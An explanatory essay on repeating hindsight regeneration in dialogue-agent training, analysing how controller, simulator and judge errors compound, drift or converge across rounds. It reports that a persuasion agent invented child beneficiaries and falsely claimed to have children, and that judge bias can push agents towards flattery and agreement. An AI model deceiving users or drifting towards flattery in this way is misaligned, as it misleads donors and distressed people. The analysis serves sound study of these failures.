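# Repeated hindsight regeneration in dialogue training: how errors compound and whether the loop converges or drifts

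## What hindsight regeneration is, and what it means to repeat it

Hindsight regeneration is a method for improving the conversations used to train dialogue agents, which are language models that talk with a person to achieve a goal, such as easing distress or raising money for a charity. A language model reads a finished conversation, finds a turn (one message by one party) that worked badly and writes a better one. The rest of the conversation no longer fits the new turn, so a model also writes a new continuation, including what the other party would have replied. The agent then trains on both the rewritten and the original conversations. Hong, Lin and colleagues built the method from four components and ran it once in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024).

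The process can be repeated. The trained agent can hold new conversations, a model can rewrite them, and the agent can train again on the rewritten versions. Errors from one run can then carry over into the next. The loop may converge on a good agent, converge on a bad one, or continue to drift.

### How a chat model learns from conversations

A chat model begins as a predictor of the next word in a very large body of text. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering, an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Developers therefore fine-tune it on example conversations, in which special markers show where each message starts and who wrote it. The user's messages serve as context, but training reduces the model's error only on the assistant's messages. The model predicts each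 of these from the earlier part of the conversation alone. The user's reaction to a message is often the best evidence of whether it was good, but this kind of training doesn't use that evidence unless someone uses it to select the data.

Later training works with scores. The model now counts as a policy, a rule π that gives a probability to each possible next message *a* given the conversation so far, *s*. A reward *r* is a number for how well things went. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard recipe, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the policy learns to produce answers that this reward model scores highly. Developers add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, so the quantity to maximise is

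E[r(s, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, and β sets how much that movement costs.

As Lambert notes, the standard training method treats one prompt and one answer as the whole episode. This works for a factual question but poorly for a counselling conversation, where an early message matters mostly through its effect on what the other person says next. Hong and colleagues treat the whole dialogue as a series of decisions. The agent writes a message, the partner gives a reply that the agent can't fully predict, both messages become part of the dialogue history, and the agent receives a reward only at the end. In the counselling data they used, each person seeking help had rated the strength of a negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation.

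Trying out messages on distressed people would be slow and sometimes harmful. Offline reinforcement learning, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, avoids this by learning from a fixed dataset with no further interaction. The difficulty is estimating the value of actions missing from that dataset. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines the support of the data at a given point as the actions that appear there with more than some small probability. Outside the support, any estimate of an action's value is close to a guess. A policy that acts on the guess reaches situations that the data cover even less well, and the errors compound. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means assuming the worst about actions that the data do not show, but this roughly limits the agent to the quality of the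 behaviour in the data.

Hindsight regeneration is meant to remove that limit by adding better behaviour to the record, but a model simulates the consequences of that behaviour.

### Why the mistake shows afterwards

In an invented conversation, a user tells a support agent that she has slept badly since a quarrel with her sister. The agent immediately advises her to ring her sister, apologise and keep the phone out of the bedroom. The user writes "ok, thanks" and leaves. The advice is sensible, and nothing in the transcript looks wrong until the user's short reply and departure suggest that it came too early. A model that sees the whole conversation can go back and replace the advice with a question about what the quarrel was over. A second model then writes the continuation, in which the user explains that the sisters fell out over who should look after their father, talks for a while and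 says she feels calmer.

Hong and colleagues base their method on this asymmetry. During a conversation, an agent has to predict how a particular person will react, whereas afterward the model only has to read the recorded reaction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about agents that use software tools in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, where diagnosing a step requires knowing what happened after it.

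Some evidence from real users supports the idea. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,155 conversations in which people privately noted what they thought of each reply. It had a model revise unsatisfactory replies using the user's next message as a guide, then trained a small model to prefer the revised versions. The small model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of instruction-following, rose from 24.6 to 44.0 per cent. With the private notes as the guide, it reached 47.9 per cent. The comparison did not include replies revised without seeing any user reaction, so some of the gain may come from revision itself.

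Hindsight can miss much of users' dissatisfaction. In the same data, users' messages revealed 450 cases of it, while their private notes revealed 1,000. Jin and colleagues also asked three frontier models to infer users' reactions, showing them the next message when there was one. Their guesses averaged 2.54 out of 5 for similarity to what the users had written. The user in the invented example was at least visibly curt. If a more polite user had thanked the agent warmly after getting no more help, a model reading the transcript would have found nothing to repair.

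### Changing the goal or changing the behaviour

Researchers use the word "relabelling" for two different operations, and results for one do not automatically carry over to the other.

The older operation keeps the behaviour and changes the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a hockey player who shoots and misses the net on the right. A standard learning algorithm records a failure and learns almost nothing. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the algorithm can also store the episode with that goal. In one test, the agent had to turn a string of bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time, with no credit for getting close. A standard algorithm succeeded with strings of up to 13 bits, and adding the relabelled episodes raised that to 50. The substitution is legitimate because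 the goal influences what the agent does but not how the world responds, so the record of where the puck went is accurate whichever goal is attached to it.

Later work applied the idea to language models. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) treats a derivation that misses its target as a correct solution to the problem whose target is the result it reached. The fullest study for agents is *Spinning Straw into Gold* (2026), in which Li, Wu and colleagues introduce Hindsight Supervised Learning. Their agent might be told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, but put a mug in the fridge instead. A large model (Llama-3.3, 70 billion parameters) reads the finished run, lists every goal the agent achieved and marks which actions served each one. A much smaller agent (1 billion parameters) then trains on a mix of ordinary demonstrations and these actions, relabeled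 with the goals they served.

On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, this raised the success rate in unfamiliar rooms from 78.4 to 97.8 per cent. With 800 demonstrations the agent reached 83.6 per cent, better than ordinary fine-tuning did with more than 3,200. On WebShop, a simulated shop where each run can achieve only one goal, the score rose much less, from 63.8 to 67.0.

Li and colleagues checked 200 of the relabelling model's labels by hand and found 180 correct. In one of the errors, the label described the agent putting a cooled tomato in the fridge when the agent had only cooled it. The relabelled goals were also skewed towards easy tasks, because those are mainly what an agent achieves by accident. Tasks that involve examining an object made up under 5 per cent of the relabelled data, and the agent trained with 800 demonstrations did worst on them, at about 55 per cent.

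Unlike goal relabelling, hindsight regeneration keeps the goal and changes the behaviour. The support conversation shows why dialogue needs this. Goal relabelling would keep the transcript and label it a good example of giving sleep advice in a single message. That would be accurate but of little use, because the user came to feel better and a developer cannot replace her purpose with another. The assistant's turn therefore has to change, and everything from that turn on is invented. The model that wrote the continuation made up the father in need of care, and nobody knows what the real quarrel was about. Changing the behaviour can introduce errors in the new turn, the imagined reply, and the score for a conversation that never took place, whereas goal relabelling can only misdescribe something that happened.

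*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) contains the one rough comparison of the two, on web tasks. Ding relabelled only the goals of failed runs and compared the result with a re-implementation of ECHO, which can also rewrite the steps. On held-out tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on successful runs scored 17.8 per cent. Using the failed runs as well raised the score to 21.6 with ECHO and 26.5 with Ding's method. Part of relabelling's lead comes from an extra stage of preference training, without which Ding's method scored 24.0. Ding suggests that rewritten runs can amplify reasoning errors, which is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

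### What a round is, and how loops differ

A round consists of making or rewriting the data and then training on them. Round *k* passes on x_k, which consists of the weights of any model that training has changed and the stored conversations. The next round starts from x_k and produces x_{k+1} = F(x_k), where the map F represents one round. Whether the loop converges depends on what happens when F is applied repeatedly. Repeated rounds are normal for chat models in general, and according to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training.

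Two loops that both go by the name of repeated hindsight regeneration can have quite different maps. Four choices matter most.

- Which models change. Besides the policy, the loop contains a hindsight controller (the model that proposes the better turn), a forward model (which writes the continuation, partner included) and a judge (which scores the result). Li and colleagues hold their relabelling model fixed and update only the agent, so the standard of what counts as success stays put. Liu and colleagues by default let the agent itself diagnose its own finished runs. An agent in that position may well overlook, as critic, the same mistakes that it makes as actor.

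- Where each round begins. A warm start continues from the previous round's model, while a restart goes back to the original one and trains it on the newest data. The choice also affects the KL penalty. If each round measures distance from the previous round's model, the penalty limits every step and leaves the total distance unlimited. Ten small permitted steps in one direction can add up to a large one.

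- What happens to old data. Ding accumulates everything and retrains on the whole collection. Li and colleagues keep a queue of 100 relabelled examples, relabel 18 new runs after each training step and drop the oldest entries, so the queue turns over within about six steps if each run yields one example. A third possibility is to discard the previous round's data entirely.

- Whether anything enters from outside. The relabelled examples of Li and colleagues carry 30 per cent of the weight in training, and a fixed set of reference demonstrations carries the other 70. In Ding's loop, the agent attempts web tasks afresh in each round, and the websites respond as they respond. The counterpart in dialogue would be new conversations with people. If the agent practises on a simulated partner instead, no human reaction enters after the first dataset, however many rounds follow.

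### Where a loop can end up

Ideally, repeated regeneration improves the agent until it reaches a plateau. Ding reports an example, again with goal relabelling on web tasks. Success rose from 17.8 per cent before any relabelling to 26.5 after one round, 27.9 after two and 28.2 after three. The share of failed runs that the judges accepted for relabelling fell from 71.5 to 66.0 per cent, which Ding attributes to a better agent failing in ways that are harder to salvage. The evidence for a loop is limited. The first round used failures from a different model, GPT-3.5, so the agent learned from its own failures only in the last two. The final gain of 0.3 points is also smaller than the variation between runs that the paper allows for, which is up to half a point. Success levelled off, but three rounds are too few to show whether it would stay level.

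A plateau is a special case of a fixed point, a state x* with F(x*) = x*, which another round leaves unchanged. A real loop only stays near such a state, because models sample their outputs at random. The support agent can still respond poorly at a fixed point. Suppose the controller always turns advice into a question, the forward model always has the user open up in response, and the judge always approves. After some rounds, the agent only asks questions, even when a user asks outright what she should do. The controller then has no advice left to rewrite, the scores stop changing, and the loop has converged.

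A loop can also oscillate if the controller overcorrects. For example, it may replace advice with questions in one round, then switch back to advice in the next because users are tired of questions. Drift is movement over rounds in a direction that nobody intended. Replies might grow a little longer or more flattering each time, without the change in any single round looking alarming. Drift may stop at a poor fixed point or continue as long as the loop runs.

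Collapse is a decline over rounds in either task success or the variety of what the agent says. An agent can keep its average score while losing all but one way of comforting people. Ni and colleagues describe how variety can be lost, citing evidence that reinforcement learning on language models often shifts probability among behaviours the model already has and seldom finds new ones. The range of behaviours it produces can therefore shrink with further training, making good but rare actions hard to recover.

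Convergence and correctness therefore have to be measured separately. A developer can test for convergence by comparing each round's agent with the next, but testing for correctness requires a standard from outside the loop. Ding had one in WebArena, where the agent either completed the held-out task or did not. In hindsight regeneration, the judge scores the imagined conversations, and its scores could rise and then level off whether the agent had reached a good plateau or had learned only to ask questions. To find out which has happened, the developer needs conversations between the agent and real people.

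## One round, step by step

Hong and colleagues began with two collections of conversations between people. In the first, which has 1,017 conversations, one person tried to persuade another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children. In the second, which has 1,053, one person offered another emotional support. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, proposed better turns, wrote the continuations and scored them. A learning algorithm then turned the scored conversations into a policy. Each of these four steps can introduce errors, and because one model performs three of them, those errors may well be in the same direction.

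### The rewritten turn

Let τ be a finished conversation, p its opening up to some point, and u the agent's next turn. The hindsight controller c_H draws a replacement

u′ ~ c_H(· | p, τ).

Here τ includes everything that followed u. In the formal description, the controller does this at every agent turn. In the experiments, Hong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the three places where the speaker could have done better, with a reason and a new line for each. They then picked one of the three at random.

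The first bias comes from the controller's foreknowledge. Suppose a donor reveals at the end that she doubts the money reaches any children. The controller can go back to the third turn and insert the charity's accounts there, before she has voiced the doubt. Another donor with the same opening may never have had that doubt, and the accounts might plant it. The deployed agent sees only p, so by imitating the controller it can learn at best the mixture

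Σ_τ Pr(τ | p) · c_H(u′ | p, τ),

where Pr(τ | p) is the chance that a conversation opening with p continues as τ. The mixture contains repairs for every kind of partner, in the proportions in which those partners occur, with no clue as to which partner the agent is facing.

The controller can also make things up. In a sample from the charity task, the worker had told a potential donor that children in Syria and parts of Nigeria live in danger. The controller's replacement line added a boy named Ahmad who can now attend school safely thanks to donors. The controller had been prompted for ways the worker could be more persuasive, with no mention of accuracy. An agent that imitated the rewritten conversations later told one user about a girl called Maria and then, when he worried that his money might go to waste, about another called Maya. The final agent also falsely told a user "I have children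 of my own", but it more likely picked this up from the human speakers in the original data than from the controller.

Errors can also enter through the style of the replacement lines. Hong and colleagues print six of these lines, three for each task. All six contain a question, while none of the original lines do. Six lines are a tiny sample, but a controller that consistently added questions would push every round towards an agent that only asks questions.

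### The imagined continuation

The forward model P̂ takes the opening and the new turn and writes the rest of the conversation, both sides of it, to the end:

q′ ~ P̂(· | p, u′).

The forward model's input omits the rest of τ, so it tests the controller's repair on a simulated partner who fits the opening but is not the person the repair was written for. This limits the damage from foreknowledge, because a line that suits only the original partner may work poorly on the simulated one and get a low score. It also discards part of what hindsight revealed about the original partner. Counselling is a partial exception, since its prompt includes the dataset's description of the person's problem.

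When Hong and colleagues tried language models without further training as forward models, the simulated people were too agreeable and too formal, which made the new conversations look more successful than they should. So they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 randomly chosen conversations from the original data, but they do not report how much agreeableness remained. Their earlier method, in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023), had a related problem. A model invented whole conversations from a task description, and the simulated people often disclosed their personality before the agent had asked them anything. A second pass had to rewrite those conversations to give the agent something to find out.

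Another problem with fine-tuning was that the model tended to write replies that an average user would give. Hong and colleagues therefore trained a second, "hard" forward model on only the worst-scoring 25 per cent of conversations and used it occasionally. They don't report how often, although this determines how difficult the simulated population is. Selecting by score also mixes two causes, since a donation of zero can come from a stubborn donor or a clumsy fundraiser, and the hard model learns from both.

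The forward model also writes the agent's own later turns as the original speakers would have written them. A new turn may therefore get a poor score because the simulated agent failed to follow it up. For example, a question about the quarrel with the sister may score poorly if the next three turns ignore the answer. This bias works in the opposite direction to the agreeable one, and the experiments don't show which is larger.

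### The score

The judge was again GPT-3.5, prompted with a few scored conversations from the original data followed by the new conversation. Its job was quite different in the two tasks.

In the charity task, the judge mostly extracts a number from the conversation. It first determines whether the conversation is finished, using six examples, and then how much the donor agreed to give, using five. Hong and colleagues chose those five so that the average donation in them matched the average in the original data. In their worked example, the rewritten turn suggests starting with $1, the simulated donor agrees, and the judge correctly records a donation of 1.0. Any error there lies in the donor's agreement, which the forward model wrote.

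In counselling, the judge predicts the person's final distress rating from ten examples, their initial rating on the five-point scale and the new conversation. In the worked example, distress falls from 4 to 2 after a simulated seeker thanks the supporter warmly and promises to see a counsellor. A polite ending is weak evidence of relief in a real person and weaker still in a simulated one. Hong and colleagues report no test of the judge on real conversations whose ratings it had not seen, though such a test would have been easy to run.

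The judge also determines which conversations stay in the data. In the charity task, the pipeline discards any conversation without a clear decision. If hesitant donors end conversations this way more often than willing ones, the remaining conversations will make donors look more decisive, and probably more generous, than they are.

Using one model for several roles removes a possible check. In Ding's study of relabelled web tasks, human raters found 5.9 per cent of the labels invalid with a single judge, 4.4 per cent with two judges from the same model, and 2.9 per cent with two judges from different models. Judges of web tasks have firmer evidence than a judge of imagined dialogue, because web tasks leave a record of what happened.

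An improvement can exist only in the predictions of such a chain of models. *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (2025) builds alternative versions of conversations from the same charity dataset and predicts total donations of $508.78. People actually gave $477.62, so the $31.16 gain is only a prediction.

### Learning from old and new conversations together

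In the last step, offline reinforcement learning on the pooled conversations, the action is a single token, meaning a word or piece of a word, instead of a whole message. Training fits two functions:

Q̂ = argmin_Q E[(r + γ·V̂(s′) − Q(s, a))²]

V̂ = argmin_V E[(max_a′ Q̂(s, a′) − V(s))²]

s is all the text so far, a is the agent's next token, and s′ is all the text before the agent's following token. If a ends the agent's message, s′ includes the partner's reply. The reward r comes only at the end, and is the real score for an original conversation and the judge's score otherwise. The discount γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count for slightly less. E is the average over the pooled data, and "argmin" picks the function with the smallest average squared error. Q̂(s, a) estimates how well the conversation will end if the agent writes a now and continues well afterwards. V̂(s) estimates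 how well it will end if the agent also makes the best choice now.

The policy combines these estimates with π_β, a language model that has learned to imitate the pooled conversations:

π(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(α(Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s))).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A token with a higher Q̂ value than the others becomes more likely, and α sets the strength of this effect. V̂(s) is the same for every token at a given point, so it cancels in the rescaling. It is used in training, where it supplies the target for Q̂ one step earlier.

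This backward passing of values lets the agent combine a good opening from one conversation with a good ending from another. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the advantage with an invented set of film reviews. Most reviews beginning "The movie wasn't" are negative, but the very best reviews also begin that way. A method that scores an opening by its average outcome therefore avoids those words, while one that scores it by its best available continuation keeps them.

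But taking a maximum is risky because it favours actions whose values the model overestimates. Snell and colleagues therefore designed Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), the algorithm used in the Hong experiments, to replace the maximum with a softer target. ILQL weights errors unequally, so V̂ settles near the values of the better actions in the data without evaluating actions outside it. At the experiments' setting of 0.8, an error gets four times as much weight when an action's value is above V̂ as when it is below.

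In a simplified case with whole messages as actions, half the agents at one point in the support conversations gave advice, with a value of 1, and half asked a question, with a value of 2. The ordinary average is 1.5, the maximum is 2, and ILQL's target is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. If π_β rates the two messages equally and α is 1, the policy favors the question by e^(2−1), about 2.7 to 1. If an agreeable forward model mistakenly raises the question's value by one point on the rating scale, to 3, the odds almost triple to e^(3−1), about 7.4 to 1.

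ILQL has a second protection, an extra training term that lowers Q̂ for tokens absent from the data. It includes this term because π_β still gives a little probability to tokens outside the support of the data. Snell and colleagues call the term's weight α and the steering strength β. Hong and colleagues list an ILQL α of 0.0. If that were the α in their own policy formula, the agent would be π_β with no steering, so the zero probably means that they switched the protective term off.

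The formulas lead to two further biases. First, hardly any two conversations share a long history, so the data usually contain only one outcome for each message at each point. One lucky reply from the forward model can therefore make a mediocre message look good, unless Q̂ generalises well from similar conversations. Second, if the formula is taken as printed, the discount applies once per token, so a donation 200 agent tokens away counts for 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, of its value. Differences between early messages shrink by the same factor, so the agent steers least in the opening turns, where much of the rapport-building takes place.

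### What people and simulated donors gave

For the charity task, Hong and colleagues expanded the data to five times its original size, so about four in five conversations were regenerated. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this data and compared it with five other agents. Two of these, ProCoT and GDP-Zero, were GPT-3.5 with elaborate prompts. ProCoT chooses from a list of persuasion strategies at each turn, while GDP-Zero first simulates how different strategies might play out. The other three were trained LLaMA models. Fifteen people talked with the agents, rated them from 1 to 5 and decided how much of $2 to give away. GPT-3.5 also played donors with four personalities (philanthropic, caring, unfriendly and sceptical) in 400 conversations per agent.

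| Agent | Naturalness | Relevance | Donation from people ($) | Donation from simulated donors ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCoT | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.51 ± 0.40 | 0.40 ± 0.22 |
| GDP-Zero | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.42 ± 0.45 | 0.35 ± 0.18 |
| Imitation of the best original conversations | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.31 ± 0.45 | 0.42 ± 0.15 |
| ILQL on conversations invented from scratch | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.52 ± 0.62 | 0.64 ± 0.21 |
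| Imitation of the best conversations after regeneration | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.35 ± 0.52 | 0.51 ± 0.24 |
| ILQL on original and regenerated conversations | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.57 ± 0.75 | 0.85 ± 0.27 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. Hong and colleagues write that their agent did best on every measure, but it scored 3.7 on relevance, while plain imitation of the human conversations scored 3.8. That 0.1 difference means little, and so does the agent's lead in naturalness.

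The donations from people do not separate the best agents. The lead over the nearest rival is five cents. If each person had three conversations with each agent, there would be 45 per agent, and with spreads this large the standard error of the difference would be about 15 cents. There may have been fewer conversations per agent, because the paper also reports a total of nine per person, while three with each of six agents would make 18. In simulation the lead is 21 cents with a standard error under two cents, so chance is not a plausible explanation, but it remains unclear whether simulated donors respond as people do.

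There are signs that simulated donors don't respond as real people do. Hong and colleagues attribute the wider gap in simulation to unfriendly or sceptical donors, who made up half of the simulated group but a smaller share of the real one. A harder audience could explain why both prompted agents, which tend to give up after a refusal, collected less in simulation than from people, but it can't easily explain why all four trained agents collected more. Simulated donors may yield to persistence more readily than people do. Familiarity with GPT-3.5's writing may also have helped the three agents that trained on it, although the agent trained only on human conversations improved too, from 0.31 to 0.42.

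The two agents trained on regenerated conversations make a more informative comparison. The one that imitated only the best conversations was the least natural agent in the test, and people gave it only $0.35. According to Hong and colleagues, agents trained only on successes become overoptimistic and turn pushy after a refusal. The other agent, trained with ILQL, also learned from the failures and got $0.57. A loop that keeps only the top-scoring rewrites and imitates them would therefore start from the weaker of the two designs.

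The experiment included no agent trained with ILQL on the original conversations alone, so we can't tell how much the rewriting added to ILQL. It also included no agent trained on turns rewritten without sight of the later conversation, which would have shown how much hindsight itself helped.

In the counselling test, 15 people each chose a problem from the original dataset, such as depression or a job crisis, and discussed it with every agent. Their reported distress fell by 1.7 points with the hindsight agent, 1.4 with the agent trained to imitate regenerated conversations, and 1.1 or 1.2 with the rest. The hindsight agent tied for first on comfort, at 3.5, with the agent trained on conversations invented from scratch. It led most clearly on helpfulness, scoring 4.2 against 3.4 for the next best agent, which is the strongest result with real people in either task. The participants may not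 have been in much distress about a problem picked from a list, so the drop in distress is harder to interpret than the helpfulness rating.

Hong and colleagues say the agent led because it readily suggested things the user could do, while the other agents mostly sympathised or asked more questions. So after one round, the agent was not mostly asking questions, even though the controller's sample lines often did.

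### Work that comes close to a second round

Hong and colleagues ran a single round, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full pipeline since. A second round would require new decisions, such as whether to retrain the forward model on the enlarged dataset. If developers did retrain it, about four in five of its training conversations would contain partner replies that the previous version had generated.

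In *Planning without Search* (2025), Hong, Dragan and Levine, three of the same researchers, return to the charity task. They leave the agent, GPT-4, untrained and give it a small learned critic that estimates how likely various outcomes are before it speaks. The agent collected $0.87 on average. This is no evidence of progress over the earlier $0.85, because every donor was simulated, all of them were sceptical and the underlying model was much stronger. GDP-Zero collected $0.35 in the earlier simulation and as much as $0.74 in this one, which shows how much such changes matter.

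*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) does repeat hindsight, but on the simulated user. A model reads a conversation and writes a description of the user. A simulator then holds a conversation based on that description, and feedback on the result leads to a better description. After several rounds, the model is trained to write the final description without the intermediate feedback, and the next training step starts from the improved model. A dialogue loop could use this method to keep its forward model accurate, provided that the feedback still comes from comparison with real users.

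Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, repeat the other half of the process. They deploy an agent, log its conversations, learn from the logs how each message affects the final outcome, train the agent against that estimate and deploy it again. There is no rewriting. Their method rests on a classical theorem. Let Q^π(s, a) be the true expected outcome of sending message a at point s and then following the current policy π. If a new policy π′ satisfies

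E_{a~π′}[Q^π(s, a)] ≥ E_{a~π}[Q^π(s, a)]

at every point s, then π′ does at least as well as π over the whole conversation. Improving each message separately is enough, and in principle one can do it again and again without getting worse.

The theorem requires correct values for the current policy, so Jiang and colleagues collect new conversations in every round. They warn that repeated improvement on old data soon leads the agent to responses that the data do not cover. Their method beat the alternatives over several rounds in six negotiation tasks, with a fixed language model as the other party. In hindsight regeneration, the values come from conversations that the forward model wrote and the judge scored. Applied to such a loop, the theorem guarantees improvement only with that simulated partner, as measured by that judge, and not with people.

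Regeneration could supply variety that this method lacks. Jiang and colleagues note that an agent that nearly always responds the same way yields reliable values for only a few messages, and they suggest prompting it to vary its tone and length during data collection. A hindsight controller could vary the responses more purposefully than such prompting.

*The Road Not Taken* (Wang and Choudhury, 2025) comes closest to testing this. Its method, Hindsight Off-Policy Exploration (HOPE), uses hindsight proposals in reinforcement learning that continues as the agent changes. A model reviews finished conversations and suggests different actions. The conversations then continue from those actions, which gives the critic, which estimates values, a wider range of cases. When the agent trains, a learned proposer offers alternatives and the critic evaluates them. Success rose from 82 to 97 per cent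 in Twenty Questions, from 68 to 75 per cent in a city-guessing game, and from 72 to 77 per cent in a car-dealer task that involves tools. HOPE also did better than sampling more randomly or prompting the agent to explore.

More hindsight data was not always better. *The Road Not Taken* reports the highest success in Twenty Questions when 40 per cent of the critic's data came from hindsight proposals and 60 per cent from the agent's own behaviour. The regenerated share in the charity experiment was about twice as large. Hindsight is also easier to apply to the game than to counselling. Once the hidden object is fixed, any other question the agent might have asked has a correct answer, and anyone can check whether the agent guessed the object. There is no correct answer for how a distressed person would have replied to a different opening.

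## How a small error grows or fades over rounds

Simple mathematics narrows down what many rounds of hindsight regeneration can do to a dialogue agent. It shows which quantities determine whether the loop converges and why the first few rounds can be a poor guide to later ones.

### Removing old errors and adding new ones

Let e_k be the share of an agent's turns that a careful human reviewer would call bad after round *k*. Suppose each round removes a fixed share γ of the existing error and adds a fixed amount ν of new error:

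e_{k+1} = (1 − γ)·e_k + ν.

The error stops changing when a round removes as much as it adds, which happens at e = ν/γ. The distance from that level shrinks by the same factor every round:

e_k − ν/γ = (1 − γ)^k · (e_0 − ν/γ).

As an invented example, suppose the hindsight controller repairs 30 per cent of bad turns in each round (γ = 0.3), while the forward model and the judge let in new bad turns equal to 6 per cent of all turns (ν = 0.06). The error then settles at 0.06/0.3 = 0.2, or 20 per cent of turns. An agent that begins with half its turns bad improves to 41 per cent, then 35, then 30, and reaches 21 after ten rounds. A flawless agent worsens to 6 per cent, then 10, then 13, and reaches 19 after ten rounds. In the long run, the starting error rate hardly affects the result.

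As γ falls, the error settles at a higher level. At γ = 0.1 it settles at 60 per cent, and at γ = 0.06 every turn ends up bad. At γ = 0 nothing removes old errors, so the error climbs by 6 points a round, and an agent that starts with no bad turns produces only bad turns after 17 rounds. These differences are small in the early rounds. Three rounds after a flawless start, the error is 13 per cent with γ = 0.3, 16 per cent with γ = 0.1 and 18 per cent with γ = 0. A reviewer who checked 200 turns could not reliably tell 16 per cent from 18, and so could not reliably tell whether the error would level off.

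The recursion comes from *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different loop, in which agents with frozen weights write lessons from each attempt into a shared memory. Applying the recursion to bad turns in dialogue is an extension of that work. The paper also makes a weaker assumption than the equation above, that the next error is on average *at most* (1 − γ)e + ν. This makes ν/γ a ceiling that some loops reach and others stay below. To prove that error can't fall to zero, the paper also has to assume that harmful lessons add at least some error in every round.

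Checking each lesson before storing it changes the shares of harmful and helpful lessons that are kept. In experiments with game-playing agents, Chen and colleagues measured a final risk of 0.65 without lessons and 0.42 when the agents stored every lesson. When a model judged the lessons from their text alone, it accepted 35 per cent of the harmful ones and 73 per cent of the helpful ones, and the risk fell to 0.28. A check against the game itself accepted 6 per cent of the harmful lessons and 85 per cent of the helpful ones, and the risk fell to 0.14.

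They also prove a limit on judges that only read text. Two populations of users could write identical messages, with "thanks, that helps" meaning relief in one and giving up in the other. A judge that sees only the transcript makes the same decisions for both, so if the error starts at one half or less, it ends no lower than it started for at least one population. This is a worst case, and real transcripts usually carry some information about how the user feels. But an imagined conversation has no real user to ask, so a dialogue loop can't replace the text-reading judge with a better-informed one unless it goes back to people.

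### A judge with a constant bias

The recursion measures only the size of the error, but a judge's error also has a direction. Suppose the judge slightly overrates turns that agree with the user. The steps below use the single-round policy formula to derive how repetition affects that bias.

Each round multiplies the probability of a message by exp(α·S), where S is its score and α the steering strength, and then rescales. With a warm start, the second round multiplies the result of the first:

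π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(αS) ∝ π_0 · exp(2αS), and after *k* rounds π_k ∝ π_0 · exp(kαS).

The exponents add up over rounds unless each round restarts from π_0. With a restart and an unchanged score S, the result is π_0 · exp(αS) after any number of rounds.

Suppose an agent can either agree with the user or gently disagree at some point in a conversation. The two turns are equally good, but the judge's bias adds 0.4 to the log-odds of agreeing in each round. Log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of agreeing. An agent that agrees 20 per cent of the time starts at −1.39, and one round takes it to −0.99, or 27 per cent. Five warm-started rounds take it to +0.61, or 65 per cent, though no single round moves it by much more than ten percentage points. The restarted agent is still at 27 per cent after five rounds.

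Repetition amplifies real differences in quality as well as bias, so a constant bias doesn't always determine the outcome. If the bias adds 0.4 to the log-odds of agreeing each round, but disagreeing is better by enough to add 0.5 to its own, agreeing loses a net 0.1 per round and slowly fades. The bias determines the outcome only when the real difference between two turns is smaller than the bias, which is probably common in conversation. Errors that vary randomly from round to round do less damage because they partly cancel. After 25 rounds, random errors with a typical size of 0.4 add up to about 2, whereas a constant bias of 0.4 adds up to 10.

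Published theorems are consistent with this picture. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses loops in which people choose the outputs that train the next model. The average reward rises, its variance vanishes, and the model eventually produces only outputs with the highest reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) adds an adversary who makes some of the choices. The loop can still reach the outputs users want most, but it becomes vulnerable when the adversary's choices correlate negatively with users' wishes.

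Restarting gives less protection than the calculation suggests. In the full method, π_0 is trained to imitate the pooled conversations. Any that the previous round's agent produced already contain its extra agreeableness, which the restarted model then learns. If four in five conversations come from the previous agent and the rest from the original source, the restarted agent agrees 51 per cent of the time after five rounds and levels off at 67 per cent. If only half come from the previous agent, it levels off at 38 per cent. The original conversations pull the agent back each round, so a larger share of them lowers the level at which it settles.

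The simple calculation's result for restarting therefore holds only if the data, as well as the score, stays unchanged. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) does find that traits reliably strengthen under continued preference training and mostly don't when each cycle restarts from the initial model.

### A penalty for leaving the original model

According to Lambert, the KL penalty is still the most popular restraint on training in 2026. It penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model, so it limits the total drift only if that reference model stays the same from round to round.

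If the reference is always the original model π_0, the policy that maximises score minus penalty is

π ∝ π_0 · exp(S/β),

where β is the price of moving, so the steering strength α is 1/β. The previous round's policy doesn't appear in this expression. Provided that each round trains until it reaches the maximum, a warm start ends in the same place as a restart, at 27 per cent in the example.

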